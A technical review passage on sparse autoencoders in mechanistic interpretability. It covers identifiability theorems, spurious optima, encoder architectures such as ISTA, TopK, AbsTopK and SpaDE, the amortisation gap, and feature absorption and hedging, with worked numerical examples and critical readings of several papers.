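Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder W and the decoder D to be separate matrices, as in most current autoencoders. Their framework also covers transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct activations from several places in a network at once. For an ordinary autoencoder, they replace the true loss with a sum over single features:

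L̃ = Σ pᵢ‖dᵢ − Dσ(Wdᵢ)‖²

Here dᵢ is a true feature, and the weight pᵢ depends on how often the feature occurs alone and how strong it is.

This approximation again depends on extreme sparsity and is informative only when most activations contain no feature at all. If a is the average number of active features, the approximation's error is at most a²C, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any activation. The theorem allows a up to 1, but at a = 1 the bound is no smaller than the worst possible loss. At a = 40, the bound would be 1,600 times larger than at a = 1.

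Within this approximation, the problem is piecewise biconvex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which rules out poor local minima. A biconvex function is convex in each of two variables when the other is fixed, but it may not be convex in both together. For example, (1 − uv)² is biconvex but not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 halfway between them. The autoencoder's loss is biconvex in the decoder and encoder as long as the encoder doesn't change which features switch on which latents, and a new biconvex piece begins when that pattern changes.

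The loss L̃ is zero exactly when the autoencoder reconstructs each individual feature perfectly. With more latents than features, many choices of W and D achieve this, and some recover no true feature. Tang and colleagues give an example with four features in three dimensions, where the learned directions have rotated away from all four. Neither L̃ nor the example includes a sparsity penalty, so the result doesn't show that the same wrong solutions would be optimal under TopK or an L1 penalty. With k = 1, for instance, the autoencoder can use only one atom to reconstruct each feature, so that atom must point along the feature.

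They also give an upper bound on the loss of the correct solution W = D\*ᵀ, but it is very loose. For 1,000 features whose largest cosine is 0.1, the bound is 10,000 times the loss of an autoencoder that always outputs zero. When no cosine is positive, the bound is zero, which recovers Cui and colleagues' case.

### Spurious optima

Training can also stop at a wrong solution with a positive loss. Tang and colleagues construct the simplest case from two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. Only the latent with the larger activation is kept for each input. Latent 1 has the detector (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½), so it responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), giving a total loss of 1. Latent 2 is dead, meaning it never activates.

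Gradient descent cannot lower the loss from this point. Moving latent 1's atom towards feature 1 improves the reconstruction of feature 1 but worsens that of feature 2, and the two effects cancel. The same happens when latent 1's detector changes. Changing both at once doesn't help either, because one atom covers only one dimension and the data have two. The loss can fall only if latent 2 becomes active again, but it receives no gradient because it is never active.

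At a partial minimum, neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. The minimum is spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere. Tang and colleagues prove that there is a spurious partial minimum for every way of dividing the features into groups, one group per latent, as long as some encoder can produce the grouping and at least one group has two or more features. They use this to explain feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays off for one of its special cases because another latent has taken over that case. For example, if an encoder can group all dog breeds under one latent, another encoder can leave one breed out and give it its own latent.

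This proves that the bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show how often training reaches them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee. They also trained an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and restarted its dead latents after 5,000 steps. The final loss was lower than without the restart. This fits their explanation, but restarting dead latents would probably help under most theories, because it gives the autoencoder more atoms to use.

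### Feature anchoring

If several solutions fit the data, outside information might determine which one is right. Feature anchoring assigns some latents to directions the researcher already knows and adds a penalty when a latent's detector or atom moves away from its assigned direction. Theorems about paired examples also rely on information that unlabelled activations lack.

To test anchoring, Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic dataset with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. No two features have a cosine similarity above 0.1, and about ten are active at a time. The autoencoders have 16,000 latents. The anchors are a random subset of the true features, and the scores exclude these anchors. A feature counts as recovered if some detector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. In the table, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and BatchTopK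 limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of for each activation.

| Method | Recovered, no anchors | Recovered, with anchors | Mean best cosine, no anchors | Mean best cosine, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 0.838 | 0.838 |
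| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 0.940 | 0.941 |

The choice of method matters far more here than anchoring does. TopK recovers most features without any anchors, even though the data are ten times denser than the theory allows. ReLU does little better than chance, which would give a cosine of about 0.15 for the best match among 16,000 random directions. The scores compare true features with detectors instead of atoms. When features overlap, the best detector for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself, so the scores may understate how good the dictionaries are.

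One of the larger gains is hard to believe. In a separate experiment with 100 anchors, Tang and colleagues report that ReLU's recovery rose from 0% to 85.5% on 1,000 features, but with a mean best cosine of 0.292. If 85.5% of the features had a match above even 0.9, the mean would be at least 0.77. The 85.5% also conflicts with the main comparison, where anchored ReLU recovered 0%.

On image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, 30 anchors raised TopK's mean best cosine from 0.517 to 0.851. Tang and colleagues had no true features to use, so they used the average embedding of each image class for both the anchors and the scores. Class averages tend to resemble one another, so anchoring a few latents to some of them could raise the score for the others without separating the classes any better.

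### What the objective forces on any data

Dorrell derives what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data, without assuming anything about true features. Dorrell does assume an ideal encoder that finds the best code for each activation, and includes the L1 penalty that the two previous loss functions lack. One result is the condition on how two features may occur together, which hierarchical features such as "dog" and "animal" violate.

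A dictionary can leave a missing feature in the reconstruction error if that feature varies widely while an atom's latent is off. But suppose the dictionary has an atom for "dog" and none for "labrador". Labradors never appear while "dog" is off, so an optimal dictionary must include part of the "labrador" direction in its "dog" atom, even if the two true features are perpendicular. Steering with this atom would then add some "labrador" along with "dog".

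Dorrell also explains why Sun and colleagues found pairs of frequently active latents with opposite atoms in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2. For one-dimensional data and a small L1 penalty, the best solution can be worked out exactly. The decoder's offset sits at the median of the data, because this minimises the total distance the latents have to cover. A variable that is at its lowest value more than half the time therefore needs only one latent. A denser variable has values on both sides of the median, so it gets two latents that point in opposite directions. An opposed pair in a trained dictionary may therefore represent a single dense variable, in which case labelling the two latents as separate features would be a mistake.

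The results on dictionary size are the least encouraging for recovery, because adding atoms eventually stops bringing the dictionary closer to the true one. When two features occur together, as "dog" and "animal" do, one atom along their sum has a lower L1 penalty than two separate atoms. With enough atoms, the solution with the lowest penalty therefore gives every combination of features its own atom, and eventually every activation. This happens even when the features are independent and the true dictionary is a local minimum.

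If the penalty is 2λ‖z‖₁ and every activation's reconstruction error has length at most λ, a locally optimal solution is also globally optimal, and adding more atoms cannot improve it.

Dorrell checked the condition on 14 million pairs of features in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations. Violations appeared when the same autoencoder processed French, German, computer code, or activations from other layers. In French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was, so the two formed a hierarchy.

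The condition is therefore an easy test of whether an autoencoder suits a new dataset. Passing it doesn't show that the features are true, because a dictionary that has merged or absorbed features also passes.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* reaches a similar conclusion in a different model. In that model, the sparse-reconstruction objective can by itself favour merging and splitting features, even with unlimited data. Absorption arises sequentially, as each selected feature changes what remains for the next. Better encoders and more data would not remove these errors.

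### A correct dictionary with the wrong codes

Suppose that training has found every true atom and reconstructs every activation exactly. The codes may still be wrong, as in the feature-shrinking example.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a workshop in April 2026, gives upper and lower bounds on the size of such errors. The upper bound depends on the coherence of the dictionary and the sparsity of the codes, as in the classical guarantees. The lower bound comes from instability between the encoder and the decoder, and is more troubling because a correct dictionary doesn't remove this minimum error.

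The paper proposes an extra training penalty that encourages self-consistent latents, and reports better recovery on synthetic and real data. But a self-consistent code can still be wrong. In the feature-shrinking example, the wrong code (0.5, 0.2, 0) reconstructs its activation exactly, so encoding the reconstruction gives the same code again. A penalty that only compared these two codes would not correct the error.

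Errors in the codes matter less for steering than errors in the atoms, because steering adds an atom directly. But researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. If the codes are wrong, a correct atom can get the wrong label and then appear to fail its steering test.

### How the assumptions compare with real activations

| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Do language-model activations plausibly meet the assumptions? |
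|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Independent features, almost always one at a time; no positive cosines; tied weights, no biases | The true features minimise the reconstruction loss; the uniqueness claim fails in some cases | No. Many features are probably active at once, and the cosine condition allows only two features per dimension |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact sparse, non-negative combinations; limited co-occurrence and overlap; a wide network | The smallest feature set is identifiable, and a simplified bias-adaptation algorithm recovers it | Partly. Sparse combinations are plausible, but hierarchies conflict with limited co-occurrence, and real activations leave a residual |
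| Tang and colleagues | Well under one active feature per activation on average; no sparsity penalty in the loss | The loss is piecewise biconvex, with wrong zero-loss solutions and spurious partial minima | No for the approximation, though dead latents do occur in practice |
| Dorrell | No model of the data; L1 penalty; ideal encoder; an optimal solution | Necessary conditions on atoms, codes and residuals | Yes for the data, since it assumes nothing about them; real encoders only approximate the ideal one |
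| *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* | True latents exist; the analysis includes exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary | Upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes | Unknown. Nobody can check a language model's dictionary against the true one, and reconstruction is never exact |

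## What different encoders can detect

Finding the sparsest code for an activation requires a search, because whether one atom belongs in the code depends on which others are in it. A sparse autoencoder's encoder replaces this search with one linear pass, followed by a threshold or TopK.

### A search that stops after one step

Iterative thresholding, known as ISTA, is a standard way to search. It starts from z = 0 and repeats

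z ← s(z + μDᵀ(x − Dz))

Each round takes the inner product of every atom with the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained, adds the result times a step size μ to the matching latent, and applies the threshold s. With μ = 1, the first round gives s(Dᵀx), which *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) points out is a standard encoder with W = Dᵀ. The paper also shows that each choice of s corresponds to a way of enforcing sparsity. ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty, TopK to a limit on the number of non-zero latents, and JumpReLU to a penalty on that number. An autoencoder is then this search stopped after one round, with a trainable W to make up for the missing rounds.

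A small example shows what the missing rounds do. Take three atoms:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 1, so the activation is (3, 1, 0). Taking the inner product of the activation with each atom gives 3, 1 and 1.8. TopK with k = 2 keeps latents 1 and 3, so it includes feature 3, which is absent, and misses feature 2, which is present, even though the dictionary is correct. Raising a common threshold doesn't help, because any threshold high enough to remove latent 3 also removes latent 2.

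ISTA with ReLU corrects the mistake. The code (3, 1, 1.8) reconstructs the activation as (4.08, 1, 1.44), which is too large. The error is −1.08, 0 and −1.8 along the three atoms, so the second round changes the code to (1.92, 1, 0). Latent 3 rises to 0.65 in the third round but then shrinks towards zero, and the code converges to (3, 1, 0).

As in the earlier example with two overlapping features, better detectors would work here too. The detectors (1, 0, −0.75), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.25) give exactly 3, 1 and 0. But when there are more atoms than dimensions, the atoms other than the one a detector is meant to detect usually span the whole space, so the detector responds to at least one of them.

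### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference means training one encoder and reusing it for every activation. The amortisation gap is the accuracy this loses compared with the best possible search. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder always has this gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once.

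To prove this, suppose a ReLU encoder recovered every code correctly. Latent 1 must output 1 when feature 1 is present alone at strength 1. It must also output 1 when feature 2 is added, so feature 2 must contribute zero to latent 1's output. The same holds for every pair, so the matrix WD is zero off the diagonal and therefore has full rank, equal to the number of features. But WD passes through the activation space, so its rank can't exceed the dimension of that space.

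The theorem rules out exact recovery of all codes, but not an encoder that gets most codes nearly right. O'Neill and colleagues point this out when they compare the theorem with earlier positive results, which assume random codes and a starting point close to the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders that make several passes.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions different methods need. With a million features and 100 active at a time, a search needs about 920 dimensions and a purely linear readout about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096, which is enough for the search but not for the linear readout. These estimates assume that the unknown constants in the theorems equal 1, so only their rough ratio means much. An autoencoder does somewhat better than a linear readout because it applies a threshold.

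O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and learned codes after matching. When they supplied the true dictionary, a multilayer encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and searching for each activation's code, starting from the autoencoder's code, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which alternates a search with dictionary updates, scored more than 10% higher than the others. Part of that lead may come from how the data was generated. The true codes were drawn from a normal distribution, so about half of their non-zero values were negative, and sparse coding can output negative values, unlike an encoder that ends in ReLU.

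On GPT-2 small, sparse coding with 100 search steps per batch produced latents that were no easier to interpret than those of a standard autoencoder. Both methods had a median interpretability score of about 0.6, while an autoencoder with a multilayer encoder reached 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the sparse-coding version poorly.

In later experiments, more of the error came from the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used true codes with values between 0 and 1, which avoids the sign problem, and tested on combinations of features that never occurred in training. They searched for codes with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA. With the true dictionary, its codes gave about 97% accuracy in predicting whether one chosen feature was above 0.5, at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. They then took the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replaced only the encoder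 with FISTA. Recovery barely improved, whether the search started from zero or from the autoencoder's code, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong direction.

The two sets of results are compatible because the encoder also affects what the dictionary learns. Each training step adjusts the atoms of the latents that the encoder activated, so a weak encoder may produce a dictionary whose flaws no later search can make up for. The same experiments offer some support for this. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, dictionary learning that used FISTA during training scored about 0.98 from 1,000 samples, while autoencoders scored much lower however much data they had. With 10,000 features, however, the score with FISTA fell to about 0.3, so using it during training does not solve the problem in general.

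On real activations the difference is small. For Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on the codes averaged 95.8% accuracy with FISTA-based dictionary learning and 94.6% with TopK, compared with 95.6% for classifiers trained on the raw activations. None of these tests used combinations of concepts withheld from training, where a search should help most.

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects the shared encoder to familiar faults of trained autoencoders: feature absorption, feature splitting, dead latents and latents that are active too often. The paper describes how reducing one of these faults can worsen another.

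### The region where a latent can be active

In the example of three arrows at 120 degrees, latent 1 should be active whenever feature 1 is present, alone or with one other feature, and those activations fill 240 degrees of the plane. A ReLU latent is active only on one side of a straight line, which covers at most 180 degrees if the line passes through the origin. Some activations must therefore get the wrong support. For 3d₁ + d₂, detectors along the arrows give 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so ReLU sets latent 2 to zero even though feature 2 is present.

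TopK with k = 2 does better in this case because it selects the right pair of arrows for every direction in the plane, although it still assigns them the wrong values. It discards the smallest of the three readings, which always belongs to the arrow furthest from the activation. This assumes that TopK keeps negative readings, whereas many versions set them to zero.

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generalize this observation into a principle they call a duality. The activation function determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. A latent can match a concept only if the activations that contain the concept fill a region of that shape, so the choice of activation function is also an assumption about the data.

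| Activation function | What it does with the readings | Region where one latent is active | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative readings to zero | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Those that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Those that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
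| TopK | Keeps the k largest | A union of wedges that meet at one point | Those that differ from others only in length, or that need more than k latents |
| SpaDE | Converts distances from stored points into values that sum to 1 | A patch around a stored point | Those that distance does not separate |

JumpReLU and ReLU detect regions of the same shape but give different values, because JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage that a negative bias causes in ReLU. TopK's regions are wedges because, once any offset is removed, doubling an activation doubles every reading and leaves their order unchanged. Only the activation's direction therefore determines which latents are active under TopK.

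Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to avoid both restrictions. Each latent stores a point in activation space instead of a direction. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every stored point and multiplies it by −λ. It then adds a constant to all the results and sets negative values to zero, with the constant chosen so that the final values sum to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, the constant is 0.85 and the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). The number of active latents depends on how many stored points are near the activation.

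One test of separability used six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all three outer clusters. Latents were scored by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's points that activate the latent. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE scored 1 on both. TopK did only moderately well on either, although all six clusters lie at different angles and its wedges could in principle separate them.

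A second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance but spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK reconstructed a cluster to within 20% of its variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. A k that suits the 6-dimensional cluster therefore loses most of the detail in the 126-dimensional one, while a k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster uses far more latents than the smallest needs. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

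SpaDE's best latents matched the ten image classes more closely than the other encoders' best latents did on activations from DINOv2, an image model. They had a perfect F1 score for four classes, including French horns and gas pumps. SpaDE also separated parts of speech almost perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

All these concepts exclude one another, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. A photograph in the dataset belongs to one class, and a word has one part of speech. This favours an encoder that works much like a clustering method. When 40 features add up in a single activation, the activations that share one feature needn't lie near one another, so a patch around a stored point describes them poorly. SpaDE's results show that the shape of the region matters, but they provide little evidence about whether SpaDE would recover features in superposition.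 Because the values in SpaDE's code always sum to 1, their total also can't grow when a feature gets stronger.

### Positive and negative values

ReLU, JumpReLU and the usual TopK give non-negative codes, so they need two opposed latents to represent a direction with two ends, such as "male" and "female". AbsTopK, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the k readings largest in absolute value and preserves their signs. For readings of 2, −3 and 0.5 with k = 1, TopK returns (2, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (0, −3, 0).

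Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman" and found a single AbsTopK latent that was positive for one word and negative for the other. They report that AbsTopK gave better reconstruction and task results than TopK or JumpReLU across four language models and seven probing and steering tasks. AbsTopK also matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Zhu and colleagues designed AbsTopK and ran these comparisons themselves, and the gain in reconstruction may not carry over to every model.

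However, individual values become harder to interpret. A zero in a gender latent could mean that gender is irrelevant, that male and female signals cancel out, or that k other readings were larger. With TopK, a zero can also have the third meaning, but not the second. A negative value is easy to understand when the concept has an opposite, but it is unclear what one would mean for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge.

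A negative value may not indicate an opposite. In the three-arrow dictionary, the activation 2d₁ + d₂ has readings of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. AbsTopK with k = 2 keeps latents 1 and 3. Multiplied by ⅔, this code reconstructs the activation perfectly as d₁ − d₃. But it omits feature 2, which is present, and gives a value of −1 to feature 3, which is absent. The non-negative code, which is unique here, avoids these errors.

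The better restriction depends on the features. Signed codes suit concepts with two opposite ends, and they would represent each of Dorrell's dense variables with one latent instead of two. For concepts that are either present or absent, the non-negative restriction correctly describes the data, so dropping it loses information.

### Encoders with more than one step

Gregor and LeCun showed in 2010 how to keep some of the search without its full cost. Their method, learned iterative thresholding or LISTA, rewrites each ISTA round as

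z ← s(Wx + Sz)

Learned ISTA (LISTA) runs a small, fixed number of rounds and trains the matrices W and S to give good codes within that number. If W = μDᵀ and S = I − μDᵀD, where I is the identity matrix, its update is the same as ordinary ISTA's. The matrix S lets active latents suppress others that overlap with them. In the first example, with μ = 1, the entry of S that connects latents 1 and 3 is −0.6. Latent 1 has a value of 3 after the first round, so it subtracts 1.8 from latent 3, exactly the size of the false reading.

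O'Neill and colleagues' rank argument doesn't apply to an encoder with this feedback. Nelson and colleagues cite Gregor and LeCun's work as a reason to doubt the standard encoder, because Gregor and LeCun needed the special architecture even with training data that paired each activation with an exact solver's code for it. An autoencoder has no such pairs and must also learn the dictionary.

Matching pursuit is a simpler relative of orthogonal matching pursuit. In the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe, each step works as follows:

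1. Read the unexplained part of the activation along every atom.
2. Choose the latent with the largest reading and add the reading to its value.
3. Subtract that atom, multiplied by the reading, from the unexplained part.

After k steps, the accumulated values are the code. There is no separate encoder matrix, so each atom is also its own detector. In the first example, the method finds the correct code in two steps. It chooses latent 1 with value 3, which leaves a residual of (0, 1, 0), and then latent 2 with value 1. The steps have to run in sequence, so the encoder is slower than one that uses a single pass.

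Matching pursuit is greedy, so an early mistake can stay in the code. If d₃ is instead (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) and features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are 1, 1 and 1.33, so the method starts with feature 3, which is absent. After its second choice, the code accounts for about 90% of the activation's squared length but has the wrong support. ISTA revises every latent in every round and, with a small enough penalty, gets close to the right code.

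### Why a stronger encoder can fit noise

The 90% figure suggests a problem for training, because the reconstruction loss is low for any combination of atoms that comes close to the activation, whether or not the corresponding features are present. The better an encoder is at finding such combinations, the less training pushes the atoms to match the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this happen in synthetic data with 16,384 known features. They reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, so that the features overlapped more. Reconstruction got worse for the other encoders but better for matching pursuit, while the atoms and codes that matching pursuit learned matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the method exploits the accidental overlaps between features, and suggest this as a reason simple encoders have been hard to beat in practice.

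A rough calculation makes the effect plausible. If the activation is random noise and the dictionary has 4,096 random atoms, the size they used, 25 steps of matching pursuit would explain roughly a quarter of the noise's squared length in 768 dimensions and more than half in 256. One pass with TopK can also pick up chance matches, but it explains less because it can't choose later atoms based on what the earlier ones left unexplained.

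This seems to conflict with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that a full search works almost perfectly with the true dictionary. The results probably differ because of what each dictionary could contain. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' oracle test, every feature had its own correct atom, so the best explanation of an activation used the features that were present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoders had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. At least three quarters of the features had no atom of their own, and the encoder could reconstruct them only by combining atoms that belonged to other features.

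## How the decoder, dictionary size and sparsity level shape the learned directions

An encoder can only combine the atoms the autoencoder has learned, and these depend on how training scales the decoder, how many atoms the dictionary contains and how many can be active at once. With the wrong settings, atoms that mix features can give a lower loss than the true features, even on data simple enough to analyze by hand.

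### Scale and shrinkage

Halving a ReLU latent and doubling its atom lowers the L1 penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The same is true for any larger factor, because dividing the encoder weights and bias by a positive number divides the latent by that number. Gradient descent could therefore keep lowering the penalty by growing the atoms, without making any code sparser.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe two fixes. One rescales every atom to length 1 after each training step, which takes some care with Adam, the usual optimiser. The other leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty to

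λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

which doesn't change when a latent shrinks and its atom grows by the same factor. TopK has no penalty to escape, but it ranks latents by size, so rescaling one of them can change which ones it keeps. Unit-length atoms are also convenient for steering, because adding αd then moves the activation by a distance α whichever latent d belongs to.

Unit-length atoms don't prevent the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Suppose a single feature is present at strength a and its atom is correct. The best value z of the latent minimises

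(a − z)² + λz

which gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 3 becomes 2.8, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and a strength of 0.15 disappears. Weak features therefore lose the largest share. Shrinkage doesn't turn the atom here, but it does affect a steering test in which the researcher sets α as a multiple of the latent's usual value. A remedy called p-annealing replaces z in the penalty with zᵖ and lowers p towards zero during training, so that the penalty comes closer to counting active latents.

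### Absorption

Sparsity can also produce the wrong atoms, as in the earlier example of "animal" and "dog". Call the parent feature p and the child, which never occurs without it, c. If both have strength 1 and they are perpendicular, an autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct the data in two ways:

| | Atoms p and c | Atoms p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for p + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
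| L1 norm for p + c | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

An L1 penalty and TopK with k = 1 both favour the second dictionary, although it is wrong. A ReLU encoder can produce that dictionary's codes exactly. Latent 1 needs the detector p − c, which gives 1 for p and 0 for p + c, and latent 2 needs √2c.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. Latent 1 has the right atom but fails to detect the parent whenever the child is present. Latent 2 detects the child perfectly, but its atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with both c and p. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate latent 2 would correctly label it "dog", but steering with it would add as much "animal" as "dog".

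The strengths don't have to be equal. If the child has strength t, between 0 and 1, the wrong atoms still reconstruct p + tc exactly, with an L1 norm of 1 + 0.41t instead of 1 + t. Latent 1 then drops to 1 − t instead of switching off. The wrong atoms have no advantage under TopK in this case, because both dictionaries use two latents.

To test the idea, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, the autoencoder learned the pattern shown in the table for that pair and still recovered the other two. Tang and colleagues later linked absorption in hierarchies to the spurious optima described above.

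In a language model, the researchers studied an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each probe with the closest latent in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. No autoencoder's latents classified the letters as well as the probes did.

In an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature and had an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activated instead. The atom of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on the words it detected, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction. Ablating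 latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the atom.

The contamination here is much smaller than in the two-feature example, with a cosine of 0.12, but the ablation shows that the model relied on it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption. It requires the main latents to be completely off, so it misses partial absorption like the 1 − t case, and it counts only cases where one absorbing latent has a much larger effect than the rest. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

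### Too few atoms

Narrower dictionaries may absorb less, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that they mix correlated features. When two such features have to share one latent, the reconstruction loss favours an atom that combines them.

Suppose the autoencoder has a single latent for p and c, with an atom at an angle θ from p towards c. If the latent takes its best value, the squared error is sin²θ on p and 1 − sin 2θ on p + c. Let P₁ be the probability that p occurs alone and P₂ the probability that both occur. The average error is then

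P₁ sin²θ + P₂(1 − sin 2θ)

and is smallest when tan 2θ = 2P₂/P₁. The atom therefore points exactly along p only if the child never occurs.

In the experiment, P₁ was 0.2 and P₂ was 0.05. For these values, the formula gives an angle of 13 degrees and a component along c that is 0.24 times the component along p. In the trained latent, this ratio was about a quarter in both the detector and the atom. A stronger L1 penalty didn't reduce the component along c, because adding c to the detector doesn't switch the latent on more often.

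Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy. When the second feature could occur alone but was twice as likely to occur with the first as without it, hedging appeared under a weak L1 penalty and disappeared under a strong one. When the second feature was half as likely to occur with the first as without it, the atom acquired a negative component along the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. Steering with such an atom would suppress the second feature while promoting the first. In both cases, an autoencoder with two latents recovered the true features.

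To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens and added 64 latents to a copy of each. They then trained both versions on another 250 million tokens and compared the original atoms. If an original atom had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, training with the new latents should have removed that part. The hedging degree measures how much the original atoms differ between the two versions along the directions of the new atoms, minus the same measure for random directions.

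On Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the score was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it stayed above zero at every width. In a separate test with one added latent, the new latent responded to style-sheet links in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new latent's direction belonged to a latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links, which fits the explanation well. However, the score counts movement in either direction, so it can't be used to determine how many atoms were mixtures or how badly mixed they were.

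### The wrong number of active latents

Features can also get mixed when the dictionary has enough atoms but TopK allows too few to be active at once. Suppose two perpendicular features, p and q, each occur alone in 40% of activations and together in the other 20%. The dictionary has two atoms and k = 1. If the atoms match p and q, the reconstruction of p + q leaves out one feature, and the average squared error is 0.2. Turning the first atom towards q lowers the error on p + q but raises it on p, the same trade-off as in hedging. The formula gives an angle of 22.5 degrees, which reduces the average error to 0.12. The first atom then has a cosine of 0.92 with p and 0.38 with q.

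With k = 1 the loss favours a wrong atom. Setting k = 2 removes this incentive but leaves a spare latent whenever p or q occurs alone. Atoms along (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) can then reconstruct p = (1, 0) as 1.33 times the first plus 0.67 times the second. They also reconstruct q and p + q exactly, so the loss is zero for these atoms as well as for the true ones and can't be used to distinguish them.

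*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) makes the general claim that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. In a language model the correct L0 is unknown, and the available measurements are less direct. In the first-letter experiments, latents from autoencoders with a low L0 tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while those from autoencoders with a high L0 caught more cases but were wrong more often. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the results varied by letter. F1 also measures detection, so a latent could score well even if its decoder direction mixed several features.

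Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had only a minor effect on the hedging degree, although BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more at very low L0. This is consistent with the example above, because the hedging degree measures how atoms change when the dictionary gets more latents, and the dictionary in the example already had one latent for each feature.

### Splitting, and whether any size is right

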